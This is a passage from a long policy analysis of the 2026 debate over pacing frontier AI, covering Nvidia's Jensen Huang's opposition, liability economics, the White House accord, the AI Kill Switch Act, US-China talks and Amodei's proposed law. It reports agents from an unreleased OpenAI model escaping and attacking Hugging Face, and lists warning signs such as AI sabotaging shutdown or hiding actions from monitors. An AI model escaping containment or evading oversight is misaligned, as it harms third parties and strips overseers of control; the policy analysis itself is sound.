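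His best reply is that labs should isolate dangerous experiments much more thoroughly. He told Klein that a system should have no contact with the outside world until it is ready. A lab could run its riskiest tests on computers with no physical connection to the internet, which would make escapes far rarer. This would be less convenient, because agents often need websites and outside software to do realistic work. An inspector would still have to confirm that the lab ran every test that needed isolation on those computers.

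### Whether markets and courts are enough

"I'm saying that we have lots of laws and regulations. Apply it," Huang told Klein. He said companies that release unsafe products face civil and possibly criminal liability. *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'* (Roach, 2026) reports that Huang does not oppose regulation in general but considers the labs' current warnings a distraction.

Liability has an advantage over detailed safety rules. A regulator who writes rules has to know in advance which precautions will work, and the rules may be out of date within a year. If a lab instead has to pay for the harm it causes, it can choose the precautions itself, and it usually knows more about its models than a regulator does.

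This works poorly when the harm is greater than the lab can pay for, which economists call the judgment-proof problem. Suppose a lab worth $500 billion has a 1% chance of causing an accident that costs $2 trillion. The expected harm is $20 billion, but the lab's owners can lose at most $500 billion, so their expected loss is only $5 billion. Spending $10 billion to remove the risk would therefore be worthwhile for society but not for the owners.

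Amodei fears that an AI takeover of the internet could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The most valuable labs might be able to pay for much of that, but a smaller lab with an equally dangerous model could not. Compensation would hardly matter if an accident killed a large part of the population.

Huang could answer that bankruptcy does not protect an executive from prison. But prosecutors usually have to prove intent or serious negligence in criminal cases, and a lab that had followed normal industry practice might be guilty of neither. Clubic's *IA dangereuses* reports that Klein's counterexample was the 2008 financial crisis, which legal liability did not prevent. Requiring labs to carry insurance would give insurers a reason to inspect them, but it would take a new law.

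Market forces have a similar weakness. Customers will leave a lab whose model deletes their files, but they have less reason to leave one whose test damages someone else's business. Hugging Face could sue OpenAI, but it could not punish the company by cancelling a subscription to the model, because the model had not been released.

Huang's position is less absolute than his statement at Dreamforce. In the Klein interview he said that if the rules for self-driving taxis had gaps, the US road safety regulator should write new ones (CNA, *AI firms should not get regulatory waivers, Nvidia CEO says on podcast*). He would regulate products that use AI and leave model development to the labs, much as Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, had recommended to the Senate in 2023. But a road safety regulator has no authority over an experimental model inside a lab.

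### Whether a lab can be both fast and safe

董 reports in *黄仁勋：AI“末日论”太过火，安全问题可以靠工程解决* that Huang does not consider unsafe technology advanced, because he sees safety, alignment and evaluation as part of technical progress. Huang told Klein that Nvidia puts about 80% of its effort into verifying its products and 20% into designing them. He said most AI labs put about 80% of their effort into making models more capable. He expects that balance to reverse, and thinks the compute labs use for evaluation could grow tenfold.

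Suppose, as in his figures, a lab uses 80 units of compute to improve capabilities and 20 to evaluate its models. If it reversed the ratio without buying more compute, its capability work would fall from 80 units to 20. Progress might fall by less than three-quarters, because some of the lost experiments would have been of little use, but the lab would almost certainly slow down.

To avoid that, the lab would have to keep its 80 units for capability work and add more for evaluation. Ten times as much evaluation would take 200 units, bringing the total to 280. Evaluation would then be 71% of the total, fairly close to Nvidia's 80%. Matching Nvidia's share would take 320 units of evaluation and 400 in all. On these figures, a lab can have both speed and safety if it can get about three or four times as many chips, but it has to choose between them when chips are scarce.

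More chips can't speed up everything, either. Researchers need time to understand why a model failed a test, and they may have to retrain it and test it again. If an important result takes several months, a lab that wants to use it has to wait.

However, poor safety can delay a lab more than good testing would. The Hugging Face attack forced OpenAI to pause training, and better isolation might have taken much less time. This is strong evidence that some safety work saves more time than it takes. Labs may still do too little of it, since OpenAI had the same incentive before the attack.

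The comparison with chips is less helpful here because Nvidia has stronger incentives to verify its products than a lab does. A chip designer cannot easily correct a faulty circuit after the factory has made a million copies, so Nvidia would bear much of the cost of a serious mistake. A lab can change a closed model on its own servers within hours, and much of the harm from an accident may fall on strangers. A lab that considered only its own losses would probably settle on less than 80%.

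### Whether a lab can stop without a waiver

Klein asked Huang about the employees' July statement, including its claim that competition prevents any lab from slowing down alone. Huang rejected the claim. "These are companies with agency," he said, adding that nobody was forcing them to release untested products. He said he had never before heard a chief executive ask for relief from antitrust or product liability law to control the company's own pace.

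Recent events partly support him. Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their training during August and September without any agreement, so a lab can stop for a few weeks. No antitrust law requires a company to train a model or sell it.

But a lab that stops, as Huang asks, may do little to reduce the danger if the others continue. Suppose three labs are each six months away from a capability that none of them knows how to control. If one stops for a year, the other two still reach it in six months.

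Huang could reply that the other two labs have the same duty to stop, and that the law will punish them if they cause harm. His case against a waiver therefore depends on liability making every lab cautious enough that they do not need to coordinate. If some labs are still willing to take the risk, the cautious ones have good reason to want an agreement.

Such an agreement would carry legal risk. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI already face an antitrust lawsuit over an agreement to slow AI development, according to TechSpot. The plaintiffs say the companies are limiting competition for their own benefit. The plaintiffs may lose, but a lab's lawyers would have to take the risk of a second lawsuit seriously.

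Huang also called for consistency: "When you're asking for regulation, don't ask for relief of the current ones." His argument is strongest against a liability shield, because a lab that did not have to pay for accidents would have less reason to prevent them. CNA reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said AI companies asked for such shields, though he did not name the companies. In his essay, Amodei asks instead for an antitrust waiver limited to certain conversations about safety, so objections to a liability shield do not apply to his request.

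Huang has better grounds for suspicion in Amodei's view, reported by Ingham, that the government does not need to take part in these conversations. Competitors could then discuss limits on their own products with no official present.

Huang also opposes a law that would set a limit without any agreement between labs. If he got his way on both points, American labs would have no safe legal way to slow down together, which would be a serious problem if they ever needed to.

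### What Huang accepts

Huang told Klein that he supported outside safety auditors and compared them to independent financial auditors. This is his clearest agreement with the labs, since Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to admit outside evaluators.

The comparison with finance supports more than he asks for. US law requires companies that sell shares to the public to submit audited accounts. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created a public body to supervise the auditors. If AI audits worked the same way, a lab could not refuse one or simply choose the most lenient auditor. That would require new legislation.

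Huang's willingness to shut labs that cannot contain their experiments raises a similar problem. A responsible lab might close itself, but the rule matters most for labs that refuse. Courts can order a company to stop doing something unlawful, but a judge would need to get evidence from inside the lab quickly and identify a law that the experiment violated. To enforce the rule, a government would probably have to give some agency the power to inspect labs and close them.

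董 also reports Huang's remark that Nvidia would never hand its computing power to a system that humans had not helped to evaluate. Huang may have meant only Nvidia's own systems. If he also meant customers' systems, Nvidia would be offering to check how customers use its chips, a much larger commitment than anything else he has accepted.

Huang also wants the United States and China to cooperate on AI safety, because unsafe AI in either country could harm everyone. Earlier in 2026, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him about Mythos, Anthropic's model with advanced hacking abilities, he proposed dialogue with China and an agreement not to use AI for harmful purposes. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, thezvi supports talks but calls this answer naive, arguing that China has broken such promises before and that Huang offered no way to verify a new one.

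Huang could reply that talks can be useful before anyone can verify an agreement. For example, the two governments could warn each other about escaped agents, since both would benefit. But thezvi's objection is much harder to answer for promises about how a country uses its data centres. Nvidia could help verify those promises, because some verification methods depend on features in its chips, but its campaign against hardware controls has made the strongest of these methods less likely to be adopted.

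The talks Huang has in mind would also be about safety rather than the speed of AI development. He told CBS that the United States should go as fast as it can whatever others do, so a verified agreement with China would not remove his objection to a slowdown. Many other opponents argue instead that the United States cannot slow down because China would not.

### Other suppliers

No other large supplier appears to have argued as openly as Nvidia against both new laws and slower development. The table lists each company's latest known position on oversight or chip rules. "Silent" means the company has no known public position on the pace of development or new safety laws for frontier models.

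| Company | Position | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Opposes a slowdown and new laws for AI models; accepts outside auditors and rules for particular products | September 2026 |
| AMD | Signed the letter against premature restrictions on open models; silent on pacing | By 3 August 2026 |
| TSMC | Silent | None |
| ASML | Silent | None |
| SK Hynix | Silent | None |
| CoreWeave | Silent | None |
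| Oracle | Opposed the AI Diffusion Rule; silent on pacing | 2025 |
| Amazon | Signed the open-models letter; silent on pacing | By 3 August 2026 |
| Microsoft | Supported licences for the most advanced models, then signed the open-models letter; silent on pacing | September 2023 and July 2026 |

The open-models letter is only weak evidence of what AMD and Amazon think about pacing, because OpenAI signed it too and still endorsed the employees' request for ways to slow down. Oracle's objection to the Diffusion Rule was about where it could sell computing power, and a company could share that objection and still support strict tests for models.

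The silence of TSMC, ASML, SK Hynix and CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, is even harder to interpret. All four would lose business if the demand for chips fell, but they may see no reason to offend their customers or the governments that regulate their exports. They may also disagree among themselves. The suppliers' case against new rules is therefore mostly Nvidia's case. President Trump supported it when he phoned Huang during a live panel discussion and played down the dangers of AI.

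### Companies on the other side

*Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown* (Gonzalez, 2026) describes a growing rift in the industry, but the rift does not neatly separate labs from suppliers. Mark Zuckerberg's company, Meta, trains frontier models, but he is closer to Huang than to Amodei and does not think labs need to slow down. He expects trust and alignment to distinguish one company's models from another's, and said that "any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind", according to Business Today.

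This is a better version of Huang's argument about markets because it identifies something customers would pay for. A company that lets an agent manage its email has good reason to choose one that follows instructions. But customers can only reward alignment they can see, and they would find it hard to tell a reliably safe model from one that behaves well in ordinary use but badly in the rare situations that could cause the most harm.

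Aidan Gomez objects to Amodei's plan for a different reason. He is the chief executive of Cohere, which builds language models for businesses and governments and competes with much larger labs. Gomez told The Times that an agreement among those labs on safety standards would be "a cartel by any other name". He fears that a few companies would use public concern about AI to dictate terms to everyone else.

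His objection applies to rules that the largest labs write for themselves, but it is much weaker against rules that a legislature writes after hearing from smaller companies. It is also compatible with having a regulator, unlike Huang's argument that existing laws are enough.

Microsoft is the clearest exception among suppliers, because Brad Smith supported licensing in 2023 and Eric Horvitz worked on the GovAI paper. But the company was also among the first to sign the open-models letter, and neither Smith's testimony nor the GovAI paper commits it to supporting slower development now.

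SpaceX and Google are also on both sides. The two companies signed the open-models letter, but Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis have said they support pacing.

### What each side stands to gain

Nvidia has an obvious interest in more compute. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter ending 25 October 2026, 93% of it from data centres. Its profit was $65.3 billion, and it expected revenue of about $130 billion in the following quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *NVIDIA Revenue Doubles in Q3 FY27 Driven by Robust AI Business Gains* (2026) reports that Nvidia also held $109.7 billion of investments in other companies.

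Nvidia's data-centre revenue had grown by 110% in a year, from about $51 billion a quarter to about $107 billion. If that growth had come a year later, the company's revenue for the quarter would have been about $56 billion lower. A limit on training compute could therefore cost Nvidia a great deal even if it only delayed sales.

Other kinds of pacing might cost Nvidia little. Huang told Klein that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $50 billion to build and can bring in $40 billion to $50 billion a year in rent. If a lab stopped a training run, the owner could use the same chips to run finished models. Huang's advice on evaluation may be sound, but a lab that followed it would need even more of the chips Nvidia sells.

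The closed labs have interests too. Max von Thun, director of the anti-monopoly group Open Markets Institute Europe, told Tom's Hardware that OpenAI and Anthropic spend huge sums on models but have little to protect them from cheaper rivals. Mozilla estimated in September that the best open-weight models were just over four months behind the best closed American ones. Huang claims open models' share of use rose from about 20% at the start of the year to about 70%. Mozilla promotes open-source software and Huang sells chips to people who run open models, so neither is a neutral source, but a shrinking lead would hurt the closed labs.

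Rules could protect that lead. If every developer had to spend $20 million on tests before releasing a model, a closed lab with billions in revenue could recover the cost from its customers, but a developer that gives its weights away might have no customers to charge. The same tests could also favour closed models for a legitimate reason, since their developers can restrict a model after release if the testers missed something.

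Kristy Loke, who studies AI governance at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware that the timing of the calls for pacing was "very suspicious", because Chinese open-weight models were undercutting American labs. OpenAI reportedly also supports the effort in Congress to restrict China's access to advanced chips, which would hold back some of those competitors. But Loke believes the labs have both real safety concerns and commercial worries, and von Thun thinks many of their views are "very genuinely held".

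Pacing would not always help the closed labs, because open developers could catch up if they did not slow down too. Altman has said that OpenAI will postpone its public offering until 2027. A lab that wanted only to protect its profits would prefer costly tests for everyone over a limit on its own progress, so a proposal's details are a better guide to its likely effect than who supports it.

A commercial interest is a reason to check a claim, but it does not make the claim false. Huang profits from AI growth, but labs' recent pauses show that they can delay an unsafe product on their own. Anthropic could profit from strict tests, but the attack on Hugging Face did happen, and Hugging Face detected it itself.

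Motives matter more when a claim rests on evidence that only one company has. Outsiders cannot easily check how much of Anthropic's research Claude leads, or whether Huang's figures for open models are right. Motives also matter when companies write the rules, because each company tends to choose the version that restricts it least. Von Thun worries about a "safety cartel", but unlike Huang, he does not conclude that existing laws are enough. He wants public authorities to decide the rules, and points to the European Union's AI Act, which requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to test them, secure them against hackers and report serious incidents.

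## September to November 2026: how governments responded

The Trump administration agreed with Huang that AI development should not slow down. On 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay appeared, Huang put a call from the president on speakerphone during a panel discussion. Trump called the dangers of AI a "hoax" and dismissed efforts to slow development as politically motivated or a Chinese scheme, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026). Huang praised the courage of an Anthropic whistleblower but said the panic had created a false choice. *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call* (Scribner, 2026) describes the two men's rejection of such fears as increasingly clear.

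Trump was less consistent about AI rules in general. In November he told the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen that the United States would not allow any global regulation that restrained AI, though he accepted that the technology had some bad elements, Interfax-Ukraine reported. That same week he told Fox News that both he and China's president, Xi Jinping, wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. In June he had signed an executive order that lets the government assess the national security risks of the most advanced systems before their release, according to Eastern Eye's *After a rogue AI incident, US lawmakers want the power*. He seems to object mainly to limits on how fast American companies develop AI, and less to the government examining their systems.

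### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. The company signatories were Huang and representatives of five frontier labs: Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. An executive order that day directed federal agencies to use the term where the law allows and to propose a definition within 60 days.

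The companies promised four layers of controls, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). First, each company will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It will also ensure that its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Monitoring during training matters because most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran an unreleased model. But the companies did not agree on a level of danger at which they would have to stop training a model.

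Second, an internal team will check that these controls work and fix any problems. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator will make its own assessment. Fourth, a committee of independent directors will receive reports from the internal teams and the auditor and make sure the company corrects what they find.

These layers resemble the financial audits that Huang had compared AI audits to, but no law requires the layers. The accord also has no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

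The auditor only has to assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended". If a lab's monitor checks for escaped agents once a day, an auditor could confirm that it runs every day, even though an agent could do a lot of damage between checks. To decide whether once a day is enough, the auditor would need a standard that the lab had not set for itself. The companies promised to meet regularly to develop standards, so this could improve.

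An auditor under the accord could visit a lab once a year, while the embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI had promised earlier in September would have continuing access. The board committee may also have limited power. At Meta, for example, Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes and could replace directors who opposed him.

The accord creates no new legal requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), though Trump called it "morally binding". A regulator might be able to treat a broken public promise as deception, as the Federal Trade Commission has done with privacy policies, but enforcing the accord this way would be uncertain. The companies agreed that it "may make sense" to turn the controls into laws later. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as pressing ahead,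 projecting optimism, and self-policing.

None of the four layers limits the pace of development. The accord is voluntary and cannot suspend the Sherman Act, so companies that used their regular meetings to agree on a slower pace would still risk an antitrust lawsuit.

Nvidia made the same promises as the labs, but they apply to the models it trains and deploys, and none of the four layers covers the chips it sells. Lisa Su of AMD, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. It is unclear whether Trump asked them to sign, so the lack of their signatures is not evidence that they disagreed.

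### The Super Intelligence Force

At the signing, Trump said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety. On 4 October he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the force would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies.

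The main visible development since then came from the Justice Department, which set up its own Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November to work with Clayton. According to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the task force will protect American AI from foreign governments, international criminal groups and fraudsters. This could help stop people from stealing or misusing models, but it would not have stopped OpenAI's agents, which escaped without help from criminals or spies.

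By the end of November, Clayton's group had apparently not published standards, inspected a lab or reported on whether the six companies were keeping their promises. The group could still become important, because the accord has no other obvious monitor. But the accord gives Clayton no legal basis to demand information from a company that refuses to cooperate.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Congress had a stronger proposal before it. On 23 July Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives, as Lieu's office announced in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The bill would require developers to keep the ability to restrict or shut down their most powerful models, and would let the secretary of homeland security order them to use it.

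The order could follow unintended AI behaviour that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. It could also follow warning signs such as an AI system sabotaging a shutdown command, hiding its actions from monitors or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights. The response would have to match the danger. According to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, officials might first tell a company to limit access, reduce the model's compute or disable one capability. The company would carry out the order itself and preserve the weights and records, and officials could inspect its premises to check compliance.

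The bill covers systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power at current cloud prices. At $2 an hour for an H100, that would buy 50 million chip-hours, or about 7 × 10^25 operations at the 40% utilisation assumed earlier. If rental prices halved, the same money would buy twice as many operations. Increasingly capable models would therefore fall below the threshold as computing became cheaper or algorithms improved.

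The definition of a covered company may be a more serious problem. According to Anadolu, a company must also offer the system to outside users and earn at least $500 million a year from it. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack had no outside users and presumably earned nothing. Unless officials treated that model as part of a larger commercial system, the bill might not have applied to the attack that prompted it. It might also not apply to a developer that only published a model's weights.

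The AI Kill Switch Act would fine companies up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for disobeying an emergency order, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). The lower fine could exceed the daily revenue of the smallest covered company, which would be about $1.4 million. A lab with annual revenue of $50 billion would take in $137 million a day and could afford the higher fine for some time.

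Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that the government was very unlikely to be able to use such a law in time to stop an intrusion. He also warned that companies might do only what the rules required instead of competing to be safer. The July attack supports his first point. OpenAI acted once it knew what its agents were doing, so an order to shut them down would have added little. An order would be more useful against a lab that refused to act. The bill would also require companies to report serious failures, which could help officials learn of incidents sooner.

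Unlike the kind of kill switch that Nvidia opposes, this one would control a model from inside the developer's own systems, without requiring a way to disable chips around the world. It would also give the government some of the power needed to enforce Huang's view that labs must close if they cannot contain their experiments. The bill is therefore a good test of how far he accepts legal oversight, but neither he nor the leading labs have a known public position on it. The supporters listed by Eastern Eye are advocacy groups, such as ControlAI and Americans for Responsible Innovation.

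### Tests, antitrust and chip exports

Chip restrictions have advanced further in Congress than rules for developers. The table gives the latest known status of the main federal proposals.

| Proposal | Status | Known positions of labs and suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced on 23 July; no later step known | None |
| Compulsory tests before release | Not law | Anthropic supports them; Nvidia opposes new laws for models |
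| Antitrust waiver for safety agreements | Not law | Amodei asked for one; Huang objects |
| Chip Security Act, AI Overwatch Act and Match Act | Congressional leaders agreed in early December to include all three in the defence bill | Anthropic supports all three; OpenAI reportedly supports tighter controls; Nvidia wants fewer limits on sales to China |
| Remote Access Security Act | Lawmakers were pressing for it in November | None |

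Any bill not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse when this Congress ends, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

The Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department tools to stop Chinese companies from renting Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, according to The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). The department's November rule partly overlaps with the act, but a later administration could withdraw the rule more easily than Congress could repeal the act.

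The Match Act would limit chipmaking equipment for China and the servicing of that equipment, affecting a different group of suppliers that includes ASML and the Japanese company Tokyo Electron. If allied governments did too little, the United States could extend its own restrictions to certain foreign equipment and factories. Nvidia has less reason to object to this bill than to the other two, because the limits might slow the growth of Huawei, its main Chinese competitor.

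OpenAI's position on these controls was unclear during the autumn. On 20 October Politico reported that the company had stopped pushing for them (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI goes quiet on China chip controls, in a win for Nvidia*). OpenAI replied that effective controls were still part of its strategy. On 12 November Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had privately told lawmakers it supported tighter limits on chips and chipmaking equipment.

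OpenAI also publicly connected chip controls with pacing. According to Kasanmascheff, in *OpenAI Reportedly Backs Tighter AI Chip Controls on China*, the company argued in a policy document that an American lead in chips would let American developers set a responsible pace and give governments more time to improve oversight. Amodei had made a similar argument in January. Like Anthropic, OpenAI would benefit if the controls held back its Chinese competitors.

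### The dialogue and incident channel with China

Chinese and American officials opened a new series of AI talks in September as part of trade negotiations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the two delegations. Later that month, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two presidents agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

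The Chinese and American accounts mostly agree. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) describes a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another round in November. The White House called it the Super Intelligence Dialogue (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026) and said that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). But in its own statement, China's foreign ministry called it the China-US AI Dialogue and did not use Trump's term.

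Bessent wants the channel to let each side send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models. As of 17 November, neither side had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, investment fund founder Stephen Wu asked whether the governments had defined an "incident" and who would be at each end.

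If agents from an American lab broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese officials might see an attack from American computers and suspect the US government. OpenAI did not immediately recognise the July attack as the work of its own agents, so American officials might not know the cause when China called. They would need a quick way to get records from every lab, and China would need a reason to believe their answer. A telephone line would help, but the United States would also need rules requiring labs to report escaped agents immediately.

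Trump and Xi met again for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The agreement limits how governments use AI but does not affect how quickly companies develop it, and Bessent said it would not change the competition between the two countries. International Business Times' *Bessent Says Jensen Huang Never Came Up in Trump's China Talks* judged that the summit had produced few concrete results.

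Before the summit, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover ways of testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the two governments had set the next session for 27 November, but it is unclear whether it took place. Shared tests could help with an agreement on pace, since both countries would need similar ways to measure how capable a model is. But Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, considered an AI arms-control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

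The dialogue is also one of the few measures that both sides of the industry wanted. Amodei and the employees who signed the July statement had asked for international coordination, and Huang had called for talks with China. The dialogue is therefore weak evidence of which side had more influence.

### How much the division influenced policy

Huang and Trump are friends, and their phone call shows that they agreed, but it doesn't establish that Huang was responsible for the administration's refusal to slow AI development. Trump had withdrawn the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, partly because it would stifle innovation, long before the labs' leaders asked for a slowdown.

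Trump and Huang also gave different reasons. After the September summit with Xi, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews. Huang said the United States should go as fast as it could whatever other countries did, and that existing laws and market forces were enough. If Huang had persuaded Trump, the president might have repeated more of this argument. Competition with China and Trump's earlier dislike of regulation are probably enough to explain the refusal.

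These explanations are harder to separate for the accord. The signatories began by declaring that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", which is close to Huang's view. Six days before the signing, the New York Times had released the interview in which he supported outside auditors. But Amodei had proposed outside evaluators earlier in the month, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had promised to admit them. The accord includes outside evaluation, which both sides supported, but leaves out the labs' requests for binding rules and limits on pace.

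Nvidia may have blocked those requests, or Trump may have wanted a quick agreement and his staff may have included only what every company would sign. The result fits both explanations equally well. Meta, a frontier lab, also did not want a slowdown. Earlier drafts might show who asked for what, but without them there is no good evidence that Nvidia changed the text.

The AI Kill Switch Act was mostly a response to OpenAI's accidental attack on Hugging Face, not to the labs' appeals. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill five days before the employees published their statement and more than seven weeks before Amodei's essay. OpenAI had just disclosed the attack, and Lieu presented the bill as a response to AI systems that take actions.

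Nvidia did not get the chip policy it wanted in November. On 12 November, the day Huang resigned, Republican House speaker Mike Johnson said there was a "developing consensus" for limiting chip exports to China. Four days later the Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* (2026) reported that by late November many Republicans were joining Democrats in demanding tighter controls.

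The labs probably contributed less to the restrictions than the scandal over Huang's relationship with a suspected Chinese spy. Anthropic had campaigned for tighter controls since early 2025, yet the administration still approved the H200. OpenAI's backing became public only when the bills were already gaining support. However, the scandal was not the only cause, because senators were already preparing in July to add the three bills to the defence bill.

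A dispute inside the administration also contributed. Bessent accused the Commerce Department of delaying controls on companies suspected of helping China obtain chips. According to Mint, the Treasury and the National Security Council then directed and wrote the November rule, although Commerce issued it. A rule with licensing thresholds for data centres around the world would be difficult to write in four days, so officials had probably started before Huang resigned. The scandal may have helped Bessent's side win the dispute.

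The midterm elections on 3 November do not explain these events well, because the new members of Congress do not take their seats until January and both parties already supported the chip bills. Democrats won at least 54 of 100 Senate seats and 252 of 435 House seats, with some races undecided, according to Novak's *DOJ Launches 'Super Intelligence' Task Force Because Apparently We're Still Doing This*. The Republicans' losses gave Trump a reason to avoid a quarrel with Beijing. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group suggested that a deal on farm exports could help Trump politically after his party's defeats in agricultural states.

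Suppliers may have had more success in changing the details of the chip bills. By June 2026 the Chip Security Act had longer deadlines and more flexible requirements than the original bill. These changes would reduce the cost and feasibility problems the Semiconductor Industry Association had complained about, but lawmakers could have made them for those practical reasons rather than because of lobbying. With California's SB 1047, by contrast, Anthropic had published its requests before legislators accepted some of them.

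The best evidence of Nvidia's influence comes from before the dispute over pacing. Negotiators dropped the GAIN AI Act in December 2025 after Nvidia lobbied heavily against it. Huang met Trump and Republican senators in Washington that month, and Trump announced H200 sales to China soon afterwards. Formal approval followed in January, about a month after the meeting, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026).

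Competition with China explains the refusal to slow down more easily than it explains the H200 decision, because many officials and lawmakers thought the sales would help China. Huang had argued that the sales would make China dependent on American technology, and members of the administration have supported that argument. The government also had its own reason to allow the sales, since it stood to receive 25% of the revenue. Even so, this is the decision Huang most plausibly influenced. Bessent said in November that the policy would not change, although Nvidia had stopped the sales and Chinese customers were ordering few of the chips.

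Lobbying disclosures cannot show how much difference he made. Companies must report each quarter what they spend on lobbying and which issues they raise, but not what they ask for or how much they spend on each bill. Senator Jim Banks said Nvidia spent $5 million opposing his GAIN AI Act. Banks was the company's opponent, so his figure needs checking against those reports, and even an exact total would not show which votes the spending changed. Reports for October to December 2026, when Congress negotiated the three chip bills, are not due until January 2027.

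## Late November and December 2026: new proposals, Nvidia's testimony and the replies

On 30 November 2026, a few hours apart, Anthropic and OpenAI published plans for limiting AI. Amodei asked Congress for a law that could stop a lab from training a model. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limits that the labs would agree among themselves. The next day Huang, who had just returned to Nvidia, gave a congressional committee a written statement.

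### Amodei's outline of a law

In September Amodei had called for slower development but left open what a law should require. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for such a law. He still considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes developers can make AI safe. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The proposed law would apply only to frontier companies, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

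Under the first principle, a company would assess a new frontier model's risks when training began and again when its own staff started using the model. It would also have to disclose serious incidents that the model caused. Most laws and promises so far focus on release, so the principle would extend oversight to cases such as the unreleased OpenAI model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. But a company could write its assessment mainly to satisfy the regulator. thezvi points out that Anthropic already has one safety framework for California's SB 53 and another that it uses itself, and doubts that anyone could write a reporting rule that Meta or xAI would find hard to game.

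The second principle is compulsory testing by government agencies or organisations they license. Officials could block a release if the risk to the public was unacceptable, and could also block training or internal use. This is the largest change in Amodei's position, because Anthropic's earlier legislative proposal would have let the government stop a release but not a training run.

Amodei wants a defined administrative process, so that officials cannot make such decisions arbitrarily or in secret. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports the power to block but thinks disputed judgements are unavoidable, because nobody can yet measure these risks well. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that expects an intelligence explosion in 2027. If a hearing took six months, a lab could use a dangerous model internally the whole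 time, so officials would probably need the power to order a temporary halt before hearing from the company.

All frontier companies would also have to accept embedded evaluators, as Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to do. Anthropic has started working with some. But thezvi reports that the labs have not given evaluators the same access as employees, partly because they want to protect their trade secrets. A law could make it easier to grant that access by punishing evaluators who leak what they see, as US law already does for bank examiners.

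The fourth principle is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a lab could not use a much more capable new model to improve future models. An agency could extend the period, and safety research would be exempt. Amodei describes recursive self-improvement as a spectrum that runs from AI models writing code for filtering data, which labs have let them do for years, to a model building its successor without any human involvement or understanding. He thinks the latter could soon become possible and that no company should do it. He intends the waiting period to draw a line between the two.

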